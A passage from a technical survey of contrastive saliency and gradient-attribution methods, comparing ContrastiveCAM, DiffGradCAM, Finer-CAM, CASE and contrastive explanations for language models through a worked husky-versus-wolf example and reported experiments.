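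It is also a scaled copy of the mean contrast, so on a normally trained network it looks much like the HiResCAM map it was meant to correct.

### Whether zero contrast means no influence

Setpal and Liu also conclude that if every pairwise map is zero at some cell, the corresponding patch of the photograph does not influence the prediction. Their proof splits each sum into the cells with zero contrast and the rest, and the first group drops out of the formula for p_t. The algebra is correct, but it treats the activations as fixed numbers, so it shows only that the cell's contribution to the last layer cancels between the classes. This is a weaker claim than that the patch has no influence.

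The activation in one cell depends on pixels far outside the patch it covers on the heat map. Each convolution combines neighbouring cells, so after the dozens of layers in ResNet-50, the area that can affect a cell is wider than a 224-pixel image. Setpal and Liu also tested EfficientNetV2, where some layers rescale every channel by a quantity computed from the whole image, which makes every activation depend on every pixel.

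The sky in the husky picture has zero contrast because no channel is active there, but it can still affect the prediction. Suppose the network recognises snow partly from the white sky above it, and painting the sky blue lowers the snow activation on the ground from 4 to 2. The snow average falls to 0.5, the wolf logit falls from 2.5 to 2.25, and the husky probability rises from 0.592 to 0.643. The map shows this influence of the sky at the ground, where the snow channel is active.

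Even in the last layer, zero contrast describes only the effect of removing what is in a cell. Setting such a cell to zero changes no probability, but setting it to some other value may change the probabilities a great deal, as would happen if a pair of blue eyes appeared in the sky cell.

Draelos and Carin's guarantee that HiResCAM highlights only the locations the model used has the same limit, because it also applies to cells of the last layer. In practice, cells and pixels are related closely enough for the maps to be useful. For example, training that pushes the background's contrast towards zero makes networks more accurate on unfamiliar backgrounds. But a blank region on a contrastive map only suggests that the matching part of the photograph did not affect the contrast between the classes. Covering that part and running the network again is a quick way to test this.

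### Subtracting an average of all the competitors

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, keep Grad-CAM's steps and change only the output. They replace the target's logit with y_t − β, where β summarises the logits of the other K − 1 classes in one of three ways:

- The mean baseline is the average of those logits.
- The max baseline is the largest of them.
- The log-sum-exp baseline is log((1/(K − 1)) Σ exp(y_s)), with s running over the other classes.

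The first two give the mean contrast and the max contrast. The third gives the weighted contrast. Taking the factor 1/(K − 1) out of the logarithm turns the output into

y_t − log Σ exp(y_s) + log(K − 1)

The first two terms are the log-odds of the target class, whose gradient is the weighted contrast. The last term is a constant, so its gradient is zero. For husky, the baseline is 1.934 and the output is 1.066, which is the log-odds (0.373) plus log 2. The log-sum-exp version of DiffGradCAM therefore gives the same map, up to scale, as ordinary Grad-CAM run on the probability, and the same as Wang and Wang's contrast from 2022.

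Piland and colleagues recommend the mean baseline for tasks with many classes. They compared each version with ordinary Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, after scaling every map to between 0 and 1. With the mean baseline, the mean squared difference was below 0.001 on all four networks. With the other baselines, the difference on DenseNet was 0.062 for log-sum-exp and 0.085 for the max. They see the mean baseline's close match as an advantage because it makes that version a safe replacement for Grad-CAM.

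Piland and colleagues state that a class's logit gradient is the negative of the sum of all the other logit gradients. This holds for probability gradients but not for the logits in the husky example. However, ordinary training makes it nearly true in the last layer, so the mean contrast is almost a copy of the logit gradient, as in Wang and Wang's bird network, which explains why the measured difference is almost zero. On a normally trained network, the mean version is therefore safe because it shows what Grad-CAM already showed, including all the features that the target shares with its closest competitor.

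Their theoretical argument for the mean concerns the variance of y_t − β when the competing logits are independent random draws. With many classes, the largest logit dominates the log-sum-exp baseline and makes it vary more than the mean does. But the heat map depends on the gradient of the output, not its value. Some of that variation is also desirable, because the strongest competitor differs from one photograph to the next.

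#### Resistance to training that targets the maps

The mean baseline does have an advantage when somebody has tampered with the network. Piland and colleagues fine-tuned the four networks for one epoch with an added objective that rewarded them for lighting up the edges of the picture. They then measured how far each kind of map had moved from its original, again as a mean squared difference:

| Map | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
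|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM, max | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| DiffGradCAM, log-sum-exp | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |

If an objective rewards a particular heat map, fine-tuning can satisfy it by adding the same pattern to every class, which doesn't reduce accuracy. Any of the three baselines cancels such a pattern. The results fit this account on ResNet and Inception, where all three changed much less than Grad-CAM. They fit less well on DenseNet, where only the mean version did better, and on ConvNeXt, where the mean version did no better. The fine-tuning must also have changed the differences between classes, and shift invariance doesn't protect against that. Small gaps in these results deserve little weight. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM should be identical on ResNet, but Piland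 and colleagues report 0.217 for one and 0.232 for the other, so something besides the formula probably varied between methods.

Setpal and Liu found a similar discrepancy without an attacker, in a ResNet-50 trained to keep its Grad-CAM maps on the object. In their examples, the HiResCAM maps suggested that the network was focusing on the object, while the ContrastiveCAMs showed that the prediction depended mainly on the background. Shared shifts therefore seem to be a practical danger mainly when the training objective depends on the maps.

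### Subtracting part of a similar class

When two classes are nearly alike, an average over hundreds of competitors hides the comparison that matters. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, instead pick a similar class f and run Grad-CAM on

y_t − γy_f

The strength of the comparison is set by γ, which is 0.6 by default. Setting it to 0 gives the ordinary Grad-CAM map, and setting it to 1 gives the map for the logit difference. The standard version averages the maps that compare the class with each of the three most similar classes, then rectifies the average. In one example, the Grad-CAM map for a blue grosbeak covers the bird's blue body, and the map for grandala, another blue bird, is almost the same. After the subtraction, the highlight moves to the wings, where the two species differ.

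Rearranging the output shows what the default does:

y_t − γy_f = γ(y_t − y_f) + (1 − γ)y_t

With γ at 0.6, the map before rectification is 60% contrast and 40% plain Grad-CAM. For husky against wolf, the attributions are (0.8, 1, −0.3), and the head, torso and ground score 1.4, 0.4 and −0.3. The torso remains faintly visible although it does nothing to separate the classes. This may help a viewer see where on the animal the eyes are, and Zhang and colleagues present γ as a way to adjust the map between the whole object and its fine details. But someone who reads the default map as an answer to "why husky rather than wolf?" will overestimate how much the body separates the two. Values above 1 cause the opposite error. At γ = 2, which they also illustrate, the attributions are (−2, 1, −1), and the husky's build appears to be strong evidence against husky.

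The 40% share of the plain logit also breaks shift invariance. Adding g to every logit adds (1 − γ)g to the output, which is zero only if γ is 1. If we add 3 times the snow feature to every logit, as in the earlier example, the Finer-CAM attributions change from (0.8, 1, −0.3) to (0.8, 1, 0.9), so snow becomes evidence for husky even though the classifier's behavior hasn't changed.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels with the highest values and measured how much further the target's probability fell than that of its most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the gap was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM. Using only the second-ranked class as the reference raised it to 0.198, but using only the fourth-ranked class gave 0.174, no better than no contrast, so almost all the benefit came from the nearest competitor. This measure favors Finer-CAM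 because it is based on the same difference between two classes as the map. On a conventional deletion test, which removes pixels step by step and tracks only the target's probability, Grad-CAM scored 0.079 and Finer-CAM 0.076, where lower is better. In the masking test, the gap was largest at a contrast strength of γ = 0.8 and shrank slightly as γ approached 1, so the invariant setting was close to the best even by that measure.

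Finer-CAM depends on having a class similar to the target. When the closest competitor looks nothing like the target, the map resembles one from Grad-CAM, which is reasonable because there are few shared features to remove.

### Projecting out the competitors

CASE, which Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, introduced to make maps for different classes less alike, chooses the strength of the subtraction automatically. The algorithm has five steps:

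1. Run the network on a validation set and count how often it confuses each pair of classes. For the target class, select the k classes it most often confuses with the target.
2. Compute the logit gradient of the target, u, and of each selected class at the last convolutional layer.
3. Average the selected classes' gradients to obtain v.
4. Subtract from u its projection onto v, which leaves u − λv with λ = (u · v)/(v · v). A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.
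5. Multiply the result by the activations, add up the channels, rectify and enlarge.

The fourth step removes the part of the target's gradient that points along the average competitor. In the husky example, with both other classes selected, v is (1, 0.25, 0.25). The product u · v is 2.25 and v · v is 1.125, so λ is 2, and CASE gives (2, 1, 0) − 2 × (1, 0.25, 0.25) = (0, 0.5, −0.5). Body now has zero weight, blue eyes support husky, and snow counts against it.

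This answer depends on an arbitrary offset in the logits, even though it looks good. Adding the body feature once to every logit leaves every probability unchanged and adds (1, 0, 0) to every gradient. Then u is (3, 1, 0), v is (2, 0.25, 0.25) and λ is 1.52, and the result is about (−0.03, 0.62, −0.38). As in Finer-CAM, the result changes because the subtracted gradient is scaled. CASE subtracts λ times an average gradient, so a shared shift cancels only if λ is 1, and here the shift also changes λ. A shared shift can turn all the gradients towards one another without changing the probabilities, so the probabilities do not determine the angles between gradients.

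| Method | What it subtracts from the husky gradient | Original result | Result after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Nothing | (2, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| ContrastiveCAM against wolf | Wolf | (0, 1, −0.5) | Unchanged |
| ContrastiveCAM, aggregated | Average of all three classes | (0.67, 0.5, −0.17) | Unchanged |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | Average of wolf and cat | (1, 0.75, −0.25) | Unchanged |
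| DiffGradCAM, log-sum-exp | Average of wolf and cat, by share | (0.238, 0.940, −0.440) | Unchanged |
| Finer-CAM | 0.6 × wolf | (0.8, 1, −0.3) | (1.2, 1, −0.3) |
| CASE | λ × average of wolf and cat | (0, 0.5, −0.5) | (−0.03, 0.62, −0.38) |

A method passes when the weights on the gradients it subtracts add up to 1.

The projection also does not quite compute what Williamson and colleagues define as the uniquely discriminative features of a class, which are those that support it and none of the confusable classes. By that definition, husky has none, because wolf also uses body and cat also uses blue eyes. The definition excludes the eyes, the main reason for choosing husky over wolf, because of a minor overlap with an unlikely class. The projection keeps them. If the target's gradient has no overlap with the average competitor, λ is 0 and CASE subtracts nothing, so evidence for a competitor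 cannot appear in the map at all.

When a target and its competitors have nearly parallel gradients, the projection could leave almost nothing to display. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps, and in all of them the remaining gradient was at least a ten-thousandth as long as the original. They also report that the maps for the top two classes overlap less than those from five other heat-map methods.

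### Replacing softmax with yes-or-no outputs

All these methods correct a softmax network's logits by subtracting something from them. Oh and Noh avoid this subtraction by adding a second output layer with a separate sigmoid for each class. They freeze the original network, copy the design of its final layers into a new branch with fresh weights, and train the branch to decide separately for each class whether a photograph belongs to it. Each photograph is a positive example for one class and a negative example for all the others, so they weight positive examples K − 1 times as heavily as negative ones. This weighting can be essential. On VGG-16 with Grad-CAM, equal weights cut the share of ImageNet photographs that their method both classified and localised correctly to 9%.

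At inference, the softmax branch chooses the class and the sigmoid branch supplies the heat map. Oh and Noh argue that the signs of the new weights are meaningful, but they set the negative weights to zero before building the map. Their comparison suggests that this zeroing matters at least as much as the sigmoid. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs classified and localised correctly. CAM, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, uses the last layer's weights directly. The underlying networks differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

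| Network and map | Softmax branch | Sigmoid branch, all weights | Sigmoid branch, positive weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 43.1 | 40.1 | 43.1 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 37.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 47.7 | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 41.1 | 41.1 | 40.3 |

With all its weights kept, the sigmoid branch beat softmax in only one of the four cases. The comparison does not include a softmax branch with its negative weights removed, so it is unclear how much of the final gain comes from the sigmoid.

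Oh and Noh also multiplied each photograph by its heat map and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On a dataset of car models, adding the new branch reduced the average fall from 29.5% to 3.7% for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but increased it from 31.5% to 43.6% for CAM on VGG-16. A small fall does not necessarily mean a good map, because a map that highlighted the whole photograph would leave it unchanged and get the best possible score, 0%.

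The sigmoid removes the ambiguity about shared shifts, but explaining why the network preferred husky to wolf still requires comparing the two classes, even if the sigmoid branch is perfectly trained. The animal's body helps to tell a husky from a cat, so a yes-or-no husky detector would likely use it, as would a wolf detector, and both maps would highlight the animal.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each by a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers update every token with information from the others. Setpal and Liu say that their method does not extend naturally to these networks, because attention mixes the tokens and loses the explicit link between a token and a place. Attention can carry information across the whole picture in a single layer, so a high score for a token in the corner may reflect something in the center.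 The sky example shows that convolutional networks have a milder version of this problem, because convolution spreads information gradually from neighboring cells.

A second difficulty arises with the many vision transformers that classify from one extra token that belongs to no patch. After the last attention layer, the patch tokens no longer affect the logits, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. Users have to take the gradients from an earlier layer, but the layers after it are not linear, so HiResCAM's map need not add up to the logit. The formula that recovers the class probability from ContrastiveCAMs then fails as well.

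Subtracting a competitor still helps with transformers. Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a CLIP vision transformer, trained to match pictures with text, and repeated them on a second transformer, DINOv2. On photographs of 200 bird species, Finer-CAM raised the share of the heat that fell inside the box around the bird from 0.582 to 0.629 with CLIP and from 0.500 to 0.530 with DINOv2. Because these results compare one transformer map with another, they support the subtraction but don't show how far a token's score can be attributed to the patch at its position.

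CLIP can score an image against any phrase, so the foil also doesn't have to come from a fixed list of classes. In one example, Zhang and colleagues used the phrase "red epaulets" for the patches on a bird's shoulders, and plain Grad-CAM highlighted them only weakly. When they subtracted the score for "bird", the map highlighted the red patches clearly.

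## Contrastive gradients for text classifiers and language models

Like CLIP, a language model has no short, fixed list of foils, because almost any word could come next in a sentence. Its input consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, instead of pixels. The network replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding, and gradient methods differentiate the output with respect to those numbers. An embedding can have thousands of entries, so the methods then have to combine each token's derivatives into one score.

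### From gradients to scores for words

One way is to take the gradient's norm, which measures its size. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the derivatives, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The other common way, gradient × input, multiplies each derivative by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products.

Suppose body, blue eyes and snow in the running example are the three entries of a single token's embedding, all equal to 1. The husky gradient is (2, 1, 0), the wolf gradient is (2, 0, 0.5), and their difference is (0, 1, −0.5).

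| Score | Husky | Wolf | Husky score minus wolf score | Score of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| L2 norm | 2.24 | 2.06 | 0.17 | 1.12 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gradient × input gives the same result whether the two classes' gradients are subtracted before or after multiplying by the input, but with a norm the order matters. The norm of the difference is at least as large as the gap between the two norms, and it can be much larger. If two gradients have the same length but point in different directions, the gap is zero, even though the token may matter a great deal to the choice between the classes. The gap also depends on shifts shared by both classes' scores, so the gradients have to be subtracted before taking the norm.

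Even then, a norm has no sign, so the token scores 1.5 both for husky against wolf and for wolf against husky. Gradient × input gives 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second, but entries can cancel within a token. If the entry for snow were −1 instead of −0.5, the token would score zero even though it has two strong, opposite effects.

Unsigned scores are still in use. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) defines a token's influence as the L2 norm of the gradient of one word's logit. In an example with the language model LLaMA-3.2 1B, it uses this score to trace the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". The norm shows that the "liberal" logit is sensitive to "Columbia", but it would be just as large if "Columbia" had lowered that logit. A signed score for the difference between the two logits would show whether "Columbia" favors "liberal" over "conservative".

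### Predicting one token out of tens of thousands

At each step, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax. It is therefore a classifier whose classes are tokens (about 50,000 for GPT-2), so the formulas for the three-class example still hold.

A probability gradient therefore compares the target with the whole vocabulary at once, which mixes the reasons for preferring it to each alternative. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". The next word has to be a verb, end in "-ing", suit a dog and describe something a person might want to stop. Single-token explanations usually give the highest score to the last word of the prompt, here "from", which rules out most of the vocabulary on grammatical grounds. Explaining the logit difference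 between "barking" and "crying" removes what the two words share, and the highest score moves to "dog". With "walking" as the foil, it moves to "stop".

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much attributions without a foil depend on whether they explain a token's logit, log-probability or probability. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the answers that a small language model, OLMoE, gave to 120 trivia questions, and compared the resulting rankings of the words in the prompt. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders) was 0.57 between logit and log-probability and 0.62 between logit and probability.

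It was only 0.47 between log-probability and probability, probably because the scale factor between their gradients changes along the integration path. Numerical error may also contribute, because OLMoE switches between groups of units as the input changes. In a separate test on 60 of the questions, the attributions typically missed the true change in the logit by 47%, even with 200 steps.

Saturation is a common problem in language models because they predict many tokens with near certainty, such as the second half of a familiar name. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing predictions to training documents, also uses the log-odds to avoid saturation.

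A single logit is a riskier choice for language models than for image classifiers. Ordinary training keeps the sum of an image classifier's logits near zero. GPT-2 and many other language models use the same matrix for input embeddings and output weights, so updates from the input side can push the sum away from zero. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) deals with this by subtracting the vocabulary's average output weights from those of the target token. It describes the result as the effect on the token's probability, but the result is a mean contrast, which gives an obscure word fragment as much weight as the model's second most likely token.

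### Early tests on grammar

Yin and Neubig introduced contrastive versions of the L1 gradient norm and gradient × input. Both subtract the model's output for the foil from its output for the target before differentiating. Their notation allows the output to be a logit or a probability, but their only example is a logit. The logit is also the better choice, because a difference between two probabilities depends on the logits of all the other tokens in the vocabulary. They also introduced a contrastive version of erasure, which replaces a token's embedding with zeros and measures the change in the output.

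They tested the scores on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. An example is "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The word that decides the matter is "Katherine", and Yin and Neubig wrote rules to find such words automatically. They then checked how highly each method ranked the deciding word for GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion. Their measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the deciding word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The table averages their results over the eleven sets of sentences they list:

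| Score | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.576 | 0.609 | 0.570 | 0.598 |
| Gradient × input | 0.596 | 0.659 | 0.560 | 0.573 |
| Erasure | 0.598 | 0.654 | 0.611 | 0.727 |

Random scores reach 0.567 for GPT-2 and 0.575 for GPT-Neo, because the sentences are short. The contrast helps every method on average, but the gradient scores are close to chance without it and not far above chance with it. On GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient × input is no better than random and beats the non-contrastive version on only three of the eleven sets.

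The averages for GPT-2 combine two opposite results. In four of the sets, the deciding word nearly always comes directly before the predicted word, as in "this mouse" and "this mice". Plain gradient × input scores 0.956 on these sets and the contrastive version only 0.716. In the other seven, the deciding word is two to four places back on average, and the plain version scores 0.390, well below chance, while the contrastive version scores 0.626. A method that always favors the last word would produce much the same pattern as the plain version, so the plain version's high score on the four sets is weak evidence that it finds the deciding word. The contrast partly corrects this bias toward the last word, and Yin and Neubig found that its advantage generally grew with distance.

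Translation provided some clearer examples. When a model translated "your" into French as the formal "votre", the plain explanation highlighted only the English sentence, which doesn't distinguish formal from informal "you". The contrastive explanation, with the informal "ton" as the foil, also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", two words already in the translation that set the level of formality.

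Yin and Neubig also compared the explanations for 10,000 foils per target word, using a set of common target words, and grouped foils with similar explanations. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and similar words. For "black", one group held other colors and another held nationalities and places. A user may therefore not need to choose an exact foil, because many foils from the same group would give a similar explanation.

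#### Whether people could predict GPT-2

To test whether the explanations were useful, Yin and Neubig showed ten graduate students in machine learning a prompt and two easily confused words, with or without an explanation of GPT-2's prediction, and asked which word GPT-2 gave the higher probability. GPT-2 was right in half of the 4,000 trials, by design. The students answered correctly 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with contrastive gradient × input. Their accuracy was 63.1% with erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure.

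The gain from the contrast is about 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, so the evidence for it is weak. The contrastive explanations also had an advantage because they compared exactly the two words the students saw on the screen. The more discouraging result is that these explanations helped little when GPT-2 was wrong, which is when people most need an explanation. Accuracy on those trials was 48.3% without an explanation and 52.3% with either contrastive one, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

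### Biographies and human rationales

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested contrastive explanations on text classification, which has only a few classes. They used two datasets of positive and negative sentences, short biographies of people in five medical professions, and encyclopedia summaries about eight classes of animal. They trained small, medium and large versions of three language models, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, and explained the predictions with LRP, gradient × input and the gradient norm. All the contrastive versions started from a logit difference.

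They also tested whether people explain contrastively. For 100 of the biographies, some annotators marked the words that showed why the person was, say, a surgeon, and others marked the words that showed why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. Three people annotated each biography in each condition. Those asked the contrastive question marked 4 words on average, instead of 8. In one biography of a surgeon, they left out "medical degree", which fits a physician equally well. But annotators who answered different questions agreed with one another about as much as those who answered the same question.

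The models' explanations changed even less. On the sentiment datasets, the contrastive and plain LRP scores had a correlation above 0.99. A likely reason is that training tends to make the two logits of a binary classifier almost exact opposites, so subtracting one from the other merely doubles it. Eberle and colleagues suggest instead that LRP already considers the only alternative when there are two classes, but LRP starts from one logit and does not use the other.

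With more classes, the rank correlation between plain and contrastive scores depended mostly on the model:

| Model | Biographies, five classes (small, medium, large) | Animals, eight classes (small, medium, large) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.90, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76, 0.74, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38, 0.48, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.79, 0.54 |

Both kinds of explanation also agreed about equally well with the words people had marked. With all professions pooled, agreement differed by at most 0.06 in most comparisons, whichever question the annotators had answered. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. The study supports the narrower claim that people choose much the same words to justify a label with or without a foil. The annotators explained a label they had been given and were not motivated by surprise at the outcome,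 which Miller considers the usual reason for asking a contrastive question.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

The number of classes is the obvious difference, but it cannot explain much by itself. Suppose that the logit gradients of the target and the foil have the same length, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine between the plain gradient ∇y_t and the contrastive gradient ∇y_t − ∇y_f is then

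√((1 − c)/2)

If K logit gradients sum to zero and are evenly spread, the cosine c between any two of them is −1/(K − 1). The cosine between the plain and contrastive gradients is then 1 for two classes, 0.79 for five, 0.76 for eight and 0.71 for 50,000, so most of the drop occurs between two and five classes.

The similarity of the foil has a much larger effect than the number of classes. If c is 0.9, the cosine falls to 0.22, however many classes there are. In the three-class example, the husky gradient has a cosine of 0.98 with the contrast against cat but only 0.40 with the contrast against wolf. These cosines measure angles between gradients, while the table reports rank correlations between word scores, so the two can't be compared directly.

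The two studies are at opposite ends of this scale. BLiMP pairs such as "herself" and "himself" share nearly everything except the feature being tested, so almost all of the plain gradient is irrelevant to the choice. Dentists and psychologists share little beyond working in health care, and a biography of a dentist usually contains a word like "dental" that both identifies the profession and rules out the others. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that their classes may be too different to need a contrastive explanation, and that a task with hundreds of similar labels could give a different result. They also found that the two kinds of explanation were less alike when the model was unsure, which is when another class is a plausible alternative.

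The T5 results allow a more direct comparison because T5 generates the label as text. Its logits for "nurse" and "surgeon" probably share a large component that makes any profession more likely than an unrelated word, and only the contrast removes it. This would explain the low correlations for the biographies. It fits the animal results less well, because there the medium T5 had a higher correlation than the medium GPT-2, even though GPT-2 had a separate output for each class.

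The studies also had different standards for a good explanation. Yin and Neubig checked whether it highlighted the word that grammatically determines which of two forms is correct. Eberle and colleagues checked whether it highlighted the words people mark as evidence, and people mark "nursing" as evidence for a nurse whatever the alternative. A contrast therefore has much more room to improve results on Yin and Neubig's measure.

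### Explaining errors in current language models

Recent work has moved from prepared sentences to mistakes models make on ordinary benchmarks. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explained why models wrote a wrong token instead of a right one. They mainly used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, programming, and acting as an agent in a simulated environment. Inputs for the agent tasks averaged about 12,000 tokens, compared with a single sentence in BLiMP.

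For each failure, they had to find the target and the foil:

1. Four large language models each proposed the first token at which the answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed.
2. The foil was the highest-ranked alternative at that position that put the answer back on a correct course. If the failing model's top ten tokens had no such alternative, the researchers looked at those of a stronger model.
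3. They kept the pair only if the wrong token's logit led by more than 1, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil.
4. They attributed the logit difference to the input tokens with AttnLRP, a version of LRP adapted to transformers. Positive scores supported the wrong token and negative scores the right one.

Most failures did not produce a usable pair. The share that did was 20.8% for instructions, 17.0% for agent tasks, 40.7% for mathematics and 19.6% for programming. For instructions and agent tasks, the main obstacle was that no single replacement token fixed the answer, which happened in about two thirds of all failures. The rates imply about 145 usable cases outside the agent tasks, but the paper's statistical appendix reports only 57.

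One usable case was a request for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style with no commas. The smallest model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction should have had a strongly negative score, as it did in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the smallest one. Tan and colleagues found that neglecting a relevant word in this way was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

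The map of input tokens was enough to reveal a cause in most of the usable cases, except in mathematics, where many errors stayed unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the network's layers. In one of these errors, the model had written "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and continued with 0 instead of 1. No word in the prompt supplies the correct digit, so the model had to compute it.

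Whether a map reveals a cause is a matter of judgment. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After the discussion, they agreed in 88% of the programming cases.

#### How much depends on the foil and the method

When Tan and colleagues tried three other foils in each of 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that most supported the error stayed the same. This is reassuring for a user who cannot find the perfect foil. It may also mean that much of the map reflects the wrong token's own logit, which is the same in every comparison. A map for that logit alone would help to test this.

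The attribution method made a clearer difference. Across 60 failures, getting the model to stop preferring the wrong token required masking an average of 1.7 of the highest-ranked input tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with another version of LRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient. With the plain gradient, masking never succeeded in 3.3% of cases. In the itinerary example, the plain gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean" instead of the ban on commas. Choosing a good output to explain therefore doesn't make up for a noisy gradient in a deep transformer.

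Larger models also gave more negative scores to the instructions, and Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that these models correct the errors for the right reasons. Some of this shift is automatic. The scores roughly add up to the logit difference, so a model that no longer prefers the wrong token must have more negative scores somewhere. Only the finding that the instructions account for part of the change is informative.

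#### Inputs that the model wrote itself

A language model's input includes the words it has already generated. In Nguyen's experiment, these received 29% of the total attribution, the question received 25%, and the system prompt, which holds general instructions, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the marker at the start of the text, which attracts attention in many models despite having no content. The question also shaped the generated words, so its own share can understate its influence. When Nguyen held those words fixed and attributed the output to the prompt alone, nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

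These figures are for single logits, but a contrast does not remove the problem. Tan and colleagues scale their maps without the formatting tokens, which often have very large scores. In one of the mathematics failures they examine, the start marker dominated the explanation of why the model preferred the wrong token to the right one.

A logit difference also compares only two tokens, while many errors build up over several steps. *GrAInS* (2025) applies integrated gradients to a model's preference between two whole completions, then uses the highest-scoring tokens to steer the model's behavior. However, the comparison is a logit difference only at the first token where the completions differ. After that token, the model's inputs differ, so the softmax denominators no longer cancel and the logits of the rest of the vocabulary also affect the comparison.

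## Testing whether a contrastive explanation is faithful

Tan and colleagues ran a deletion test when they masked input tokens until a language model no longer favored the wrong word. Such a test removes the features that an attribution map ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. A large change suggests that the map is faithful, meaning that it matches what drives the output. But a classifier has several outputs, and a map can be faithful to one and misleading about another.

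### Faithful to which output

In the three-class example, setting one feature at a time to 0 has these effects:

| Feature set to 0 | Husky logit | Husky probability | Husky logit minus wolf logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.592 | 0.5 |
| Body | 1 | 0.452 | 0.5 |
| Blue eyes | 2 | 0.359 | −0.5 |
| Snow | 3 | 0.690 | 1 |

The body has the largest effect on the husky logit but none on the logit difference. Blue eyes have the largest effect on the husky probability.

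The map for the husky logit, (2, 1, 0), predicts every change in that logit exactly, and the map for the logit difference, (0, 1, −0.5), does the same for the difference. Each map is therefore faithful to its own output but not to the other's.

A full deletion test removes the features one after another in the map's order and averages the output along the way. A lower average counts as better. The husky map ranks body first, and the contrastive map, which explains the logit difference, ranks blue eyes first. The husky map scores better if the test tracks the husky logit (0.83 against 1.17), but the contrastive map scores better if it tracks the husky probability (0.365 against 0.396).

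According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2026), existing tests measure almost exclusively how the highlighted pixels affect the score of a single class. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) records the target's probability at 128 levels of masking. It uses only correctly classified images, which excludes the errors, where a contrast with the true class would be most useful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that results depend on whether the test measures confidence in the predicted class or the true class.

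### Small steps along the gradient

Wang and Wang tested their weighted contrast with very small changes to pictures and then with large ones. They made the small changes on ImageNet, moving each pixel value up or down according to a map's signs. Each value moved in 1, 2 or 10 equal steps, by at most ε in total.

The weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the networks' accuracy the most, and the husky example shows why. Moving each feature by 0.1 according to the signs of the logit gradient increases body and blue eyes, which raises the husky probability from 0.592 to 0.620. Following the signs of the weighted contrast also reduces snow. The husky logit rises by the same 0.3, but the probability rises further, to 0.631.

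Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer versions of the nine pretrained networks. The weighted and max contrasts raised the probability and accuracy, while the logit gradient and the nearly identical mean contrast raised the logit.

Eriksson and colleagues first had to correct the published method. After each step, the procedure should keep every pixel value within ε of its original value and within the valid range from 0 to 1. The printed formula used the looser limit at each end instead of the tighter one, so it imposed no real limit. The paper also gave ε as 0.001, but they learned after contacting Wang and Wang that it had been 0.003. Even the larger value is less than one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the experiment still tests local sensitivity.

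### Keeping only part of the picture

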